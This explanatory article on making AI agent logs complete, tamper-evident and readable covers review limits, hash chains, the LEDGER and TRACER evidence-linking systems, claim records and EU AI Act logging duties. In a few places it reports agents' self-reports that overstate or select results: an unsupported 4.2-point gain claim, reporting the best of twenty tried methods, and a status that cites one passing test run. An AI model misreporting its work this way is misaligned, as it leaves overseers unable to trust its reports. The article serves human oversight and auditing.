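"2 of 2 lines" shows that the output is complete. If an output is too long to display, the harness can save it in a separate file and write "lines 1 to 100 of 4,212" in the entry. In the backup example, the operator had to work out from a different command that the output was incomplete. LEDGER, the tracing system by Kim and colleagues, does something similar for the whole log by adding a record of the gap where the session transcript has missing or unfamiliar rows.

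The harness should save the exit status of every command in a pipeline, because the last command's status can hide an earlier failure. If the agent discarded the error messages, the harness cannot save them, but the exact command at least shows that the agent discarded them. The "written by" line matters because some harnesses store the agent's commentary in the same file as real outputs.

Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, propose a comparable list for what a research agent makes. Each table, figure, code version or final claim would have an identifier, type, time, status, hash or link to its contents, and a record of the operation that created it.

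### How to keep a log short

The surest way to get a short log is to assign a small task. An operator can ask an agent to review last night's backups rather than to look after the backups in general. But the operator then has to divide up the work, and errors can arise between the parts. For example, one agent may export sizes in one unit and the next may read them in another, with nothing wrong in either log.

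The operator can also keep the inputs from changing by giving the agent a copy of the files instead of access to the live system. The checker can then open exactly the data that the agent used. But the copy may be out of date within hours, and the agent can't look up anything the operator forgot to include.

The harness can also limit the number of actions between reviews. If it stops after every 20 actions, the operator has about ten minutes of reading at thirty seconds an entry. The agent has to wait during each review, and frequent stops may lead people to approve by habit. An agent can also bypass the limit unintentionally, because writing and running a script of fifty commands counts as only two actions. The harness should therefore log the commands inside the script too.

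If a person reviews the log after a fixed number of actions, a mistake and its consequences may fall in different reviews. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) gives the example of an out-of-date item in an agent's memory at step 3 that leads to a failure at step 18. With a review every ten actions, the operator would have approved step 3 before the failure appeared. The paper also points out that designers have no agreed unit to record, since a single call to the model is too small and a full run is expensive.

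If each task has its own log, the reader doesn't have to search a file covering a whole week for the relevant entries. But a setting the agent changed on Monday can affect Tuesday's task without appearing in Tuesday's log, so each log's first entry should list any earlier logs the task depends on.

Finally, the harness should write a closing entry with the number of entries, the reason the run ended and the hashes of the files the run left behind. If this entry is missing, a reader can see that the log is incomplete. In the Magentic-One runs that a content filter cut short, it would have shown that the final answer did not come from an agent. The entry is easy to add, but it shows only that the log is complete, and a reader could mistake it for proof that the agent finished the task.

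All five measures limit what the agent does or mark where the record begins and ends. Deleting entries also shortens a log, but it doesn't undo the actions they recorded. If one of 59 actions was wrong and the harness keeps 15 entries at random, there is only about a 25% chance that it keeps the entry for the wrong action.

A model that selects the important entries would do better than random selection, but HANSEL's model still missed about one in seven relevant pages. A shortened log also can't confirm a claim that something didn't happen, because that requires checking the whole log.

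If the operator instead divides the work into four tasks of about 15 actions, every action stays in a log short enough for a person to read in full. The total amount of reading is the same, but the operator can correct a mistake in the first task before the other three build on it. To read less in total, the operator has to ask the agent to do less or collapse routine entries that the reader can expand again.

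### Protecting the log from later changes

To keep the log append-only, the harness should run under a user account that the agent can't control, or send each entry to another machine that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Yin and colleagues apply the same rule to claims. If someone later finds that a claim is false, the claim stays in the log and a new record of the contradiction is added.

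A harness can miss actions that happen outside its tool calls, such as when an agent writes a script that another program runs an hour later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that records activity from the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls access to files and the network. The tool labels each exchange with the model and passes the label on to the programs, files and network connections involved. When an unrelated program later uses one of those files, the tool can still connect its action to the original exchange. Bao and colleagues say existing methods fail in such delayed cases.

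A hash chain makes it possible to detect changes to a log after the harness has written it. The hash of each record also depends on the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, \text{record}_i),$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value. To see how this works, suppose that each record is a number, that $h_0 = 0$, and that the hash function is

$$h_i = (10\,h_{i-1} + \text{record}_i) \bmod 97,$$

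where "mod 97" means the remainder after division by 97. For the records 20, 24 and 1820, the hashes are 20, 30 and 83. If someone changes the 24 to 23, they become 20, 29 and 73. An operator who noted the final 83 can recompute the chain and see that the log has changed.

This simple function is easy to get around, because changing the 1820 to 1830 as well brings the final hash back to 83. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a second set of records with the same hash.

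Such a function lets the operator detect any later change, deletion, insertion or reordering, provided the final hash is stored where nobody can alter it. Otherwise, someone who can rewrite the whole log can recompute every hash, or delete the last five entries and leave a chain that is still valid.

Like the seal described earlier, a hash chain can't reveal an event that the harness never recorded. It also can't show that an input was wrong. If the agent read yesterday's `backups.csv`, the chain protects an accurate record of the agent checking the wrong night's backups. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace evidence in agent runs, accordingly separates how a link between two records came to exist from how well a system protects the trace against changes.

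A hash chain adds little for an operator who reads twenty entries a few minutes after the run. It is more useful to an auditor who reads the log months later, after several people have had access to it.

### From a claim to its data in LEDGER

Even when a log is complete and unaltered, the reader still has to work out which entries support which claim. LEDGER is meant to help by building a graph of items (nodes) joined by links (edges) on top of the log. It runs alongside an ordinary session, and Kim and colleagues tested it with Codex.

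LEDGER first records the session using hooks, which are small programs that Codex can run at certain moments, such as before and after a tool call. The hooks save what happened and copy the session transcript, which is the main source because hooks may miss some tool calls. LEDGER then sorts the transcript's rows into Trace Records, such as messages, tool calls and results, each with a link to the original row.

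Next, LEDGER groups related records into Evidence Nodes. For example, a command and its output become one node because they share an identifier. Files, tables, plots and other artifacts have their own nodes. LEDGER then groups Evidence Nodes into Workflow Nodes, which represent phases of the task such as planning, inspecting data or validating a result.

Finally, it adds edges that describe how the nodes relate. A "produces" edge runs from a command to a file it created, "checked by" runs from a change or result to the step that tested it, and "supports" runs from evidence to a claim. The other types are "uses" for inputs, "informs" for results that shape a later step, and "frames" for requirements or plans.

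In the air-quality example, the agent had to calculate each pollutant's average level for every hour of the day and find the peak hour. A reviewer can start with the final claim about the daily pattern and follow the links to the report, the hourly table and the plot. From there, the links lead back through the commands that previewed these files, the successful run of the script, the repairs to it and the failed first run. The reviewer can then follow them to the agent's plan and to the earlier steps in which it previewed the source file, counted its rows and looked at the last ones.

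The reviewer still has to open the data at the end of this path to rule out the missing-value error mentioned earlier. Suppose the file uses −200 to mark a missing value, and an hour has 95 real readings with an average of 50 and five missing ones. A script with that error would report

$$\frac{95 \times 50 - 5 \times 200}{100} = 37.5$$

instead of 50. The graph could look the same in both cases. The reviewer would have to read the script, compare the table of missing values with the source, or recalculate one hour by hand.

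In the second case study, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library, that finds a shortest path through a list of required points. After the first version passed its tests, the agent checked how similar functions handle missing points, added a safeguard and wrote another test. The agent reported only one passing test run in its final status, but the trace shows which test covered which behaviour, so a reviewer can see what "tests pass" refers to.

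A reviewer can trust some layers of the graph more than others. LEDGER creates the Trace Records by fixed rules, so the same transcript gives the same records. A language model creates everything above them, deciding which records belong together, what kind of step they represent and which edges to draw. A "supports" edge is therefore the model's judgment that a piece of evidence supports a claim. The small model that judged claims for Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich often overstated the support for them, and if LEDGER's model did the same, the reader would see what looked like proper support.

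Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these choices may be wrong or may vary between attempts, and they call for tests of whether repeated attempts on the same session produce a stable graph. They keep the original records visible so that a reviewer can check the model's work. Their evidence is these two case studies, both with GPT-5.5. They did not test whether people find more errors with LEDGER than with a plain log, and the experiments with other displays are a reason not to assume so. For a run with three commands, reading the log is quicker than learning to use the graph.

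### Other ways to link claims and evidence

LEDGER has a separate model work out the links from the record. *TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the agent to write the links as it answers questions about images, using tools such as a text reader and a calculator. For each sentence of its answer, the agent names the tool call it relied on, the relevant part of the output and whether the sentence quotes, condenses or draws an inference from that output.

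These links are part of the agent's self-report, so Yu and colleagues check them. The checks cover whether the format is valid, whether the cited call exists, whether its output contains the cited evidence and whether the evidence supports the sentence. Training uses the score

$$R_{\text{trace}} = C \prod_{i,j} v_{ij},$$

where $C$ is 1 if the format is valid and $v_{ij}$ is 1 if link $j$ of sentence $i$ passes the other checks. All these values are otherwise 0, so a single invented citation reduces the whole score to zero.

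Training with this score raised the model's accuracy at giving traceable evidence from 77.5% to 93.6%, and the share of correct answers from 73.6% to 78.2%. More than a fifth of the answers were still wrong, so good citations don't guarantee a correct answer. The results come from an automated benchmark of 2,550 questions and don't show whether the links help a person find errors.

When building their training data, Yu and colleagues removed each piece of cited evidence and repeated the evaluation. If neither the answer nor its links changed, they discarded the example, because the citation might be unnecessary or wrong. An operator can apply the same test by covering the cited row and asking whether the claim still seems justified. If it does, that row may not be what supports the claim.

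Yin and colleagues propose giving each important claim its own record. In their example, an agent's report credits a new method with a gain of 4.2 percentage points in accuracy, while the log of the experiment records less improvement than that, or none at all. The record points to the row and value that the claim relies on. A program or a person compares the two numbers, marks the claim "unsupported" and gives the reason. A reviewer can then retrieve all unsupported claims instead of searching through hundreds of model calls.

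One scheme distinguishes a claim's origin from its evidence. A sentence in a final report may come from an earlier draft even though the data never supported it. The scheme also keeps records of rejected candidates and failed attempts. An operator could use these to see that an agent had tried twenty methods and reported the best, which wouldn't appear in the log of the winning run. But the scheme is a proposal with worked examples, and a claim that nobody extracts from the report will have no record to check.

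### What EU law requires

Calls for readable records of agents' activity predate these systems. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023) recommended making an agent's activity legible. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Chan and colleagues, considered activity logs, agent identifiers and real-time monitoring.

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI safety components in some regulated products, as well as systems for listed uses such as identifying people from a distance by their biometric data. An agent that reviews a company's backup table probably falls outside this group.

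The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk AI system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The fuller text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* says that the logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification: when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result.

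Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have suitable interface tools so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). The people responsible must be able to monitor the system, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware that they may rely on it too much (European Commission, *Article 14*).

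Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Providers develop a system, or have it developed, and offer it under their own name, and deployers are the organizations that use it. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers to monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

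None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2, 2028 for systems connected with regulated products. The amendment left the wording of the four articles unchanged but allows the European Commission to limit Articles 12, 14 and 19 for some products where other EU law gives at least equivalent protection. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

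Article 12 doesn't explicitly require a log that a person can read. *Record-keeping*, aai-institute's guide to the Act, notes that the law gives no specific guidance on what data to record. A log of codes that only software can interpret might therefore satisfy Article 12.

The law could arguably be read as requiring readable logs. Article 12 requires logs to support the monitoring that deployers carry out, and Article 14 requires that people be able to understand what they are overseeing. A deployer whose staff can't understand the logs will find both monitoring and oversight difficult. But a provider could answer that a dashboard based on the logs is enough. The Commission's planned guidelines on these articles may settle the question. The current text requires traceability and effective oversight, and a readable log is one way to provide them.

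The requirement to make people aware of overreliance may also achieve little by itself. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment left most of the hidden defects in place despite a warning about incomplete tests. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how a system's design and context of use cause overreliance.

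### Privacy and storage

A complete log can contain information that nobody should keep. If an agent prints a table of salaries, the log contains a second copy, which more people may read than the original. *Soei* (2026), a paper on observing software agents, warns that the session logs of commercial coding tools may contain secrets. A tool like AgentLoupe adds to the risk because it reads exchanges with the model in unencrypted form.

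The harness can remove passwords before it saves an entry and mark each removal. It can also keep sensitive outputs in a separate file with stricter access and an earlier deletion date. If the log uses a hash chain, the entry contains a hash of the output instead of the output itself, so deleting the file doesn't break the chain.

A plain hash is not enough to hide a short value. Someone who knows that an output is a salary below 200,000 can compute the hash of every whole number up to that limit and look for a match. The harness should add a long random number to the output before computing the hash, and delete that number together with the file. The operator has to finish checking the output before this deletion, because nobody can check it afterward. EU data protection law still applies to personal data in these logs, and overrides the six-month minimum where it requires otherwise.

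Storage is rarely a serious obstacle for text. Suppose every one of 59 actions produces 30,000 characters of output, which is the limit in one harness described earlier. A session then takes up about 1.8 MB. An organization that ran 1,000 such sessions a day and kept the logs for 180 days would need

$$1{,}000 \times 180 \times 1.77\ \text{MB} \approx 320\ \text{GB},$$

which is about the size of the `video` backup from a single night in the worked example. Screenshots need much more space. At 1 MB per action, the same sessions would take up more than 10 TB, so an organization might keep only those that support a claim, at the risk of discarding one that would have revealed an error.

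Old logs can also become unreadable even when the files are intact. *Soei* notes that vendors change the format of their session logs without notice, so a program that reads today's logs may fail on next year's. An operator can avoid this by exporting each log to plain text when the task ends.
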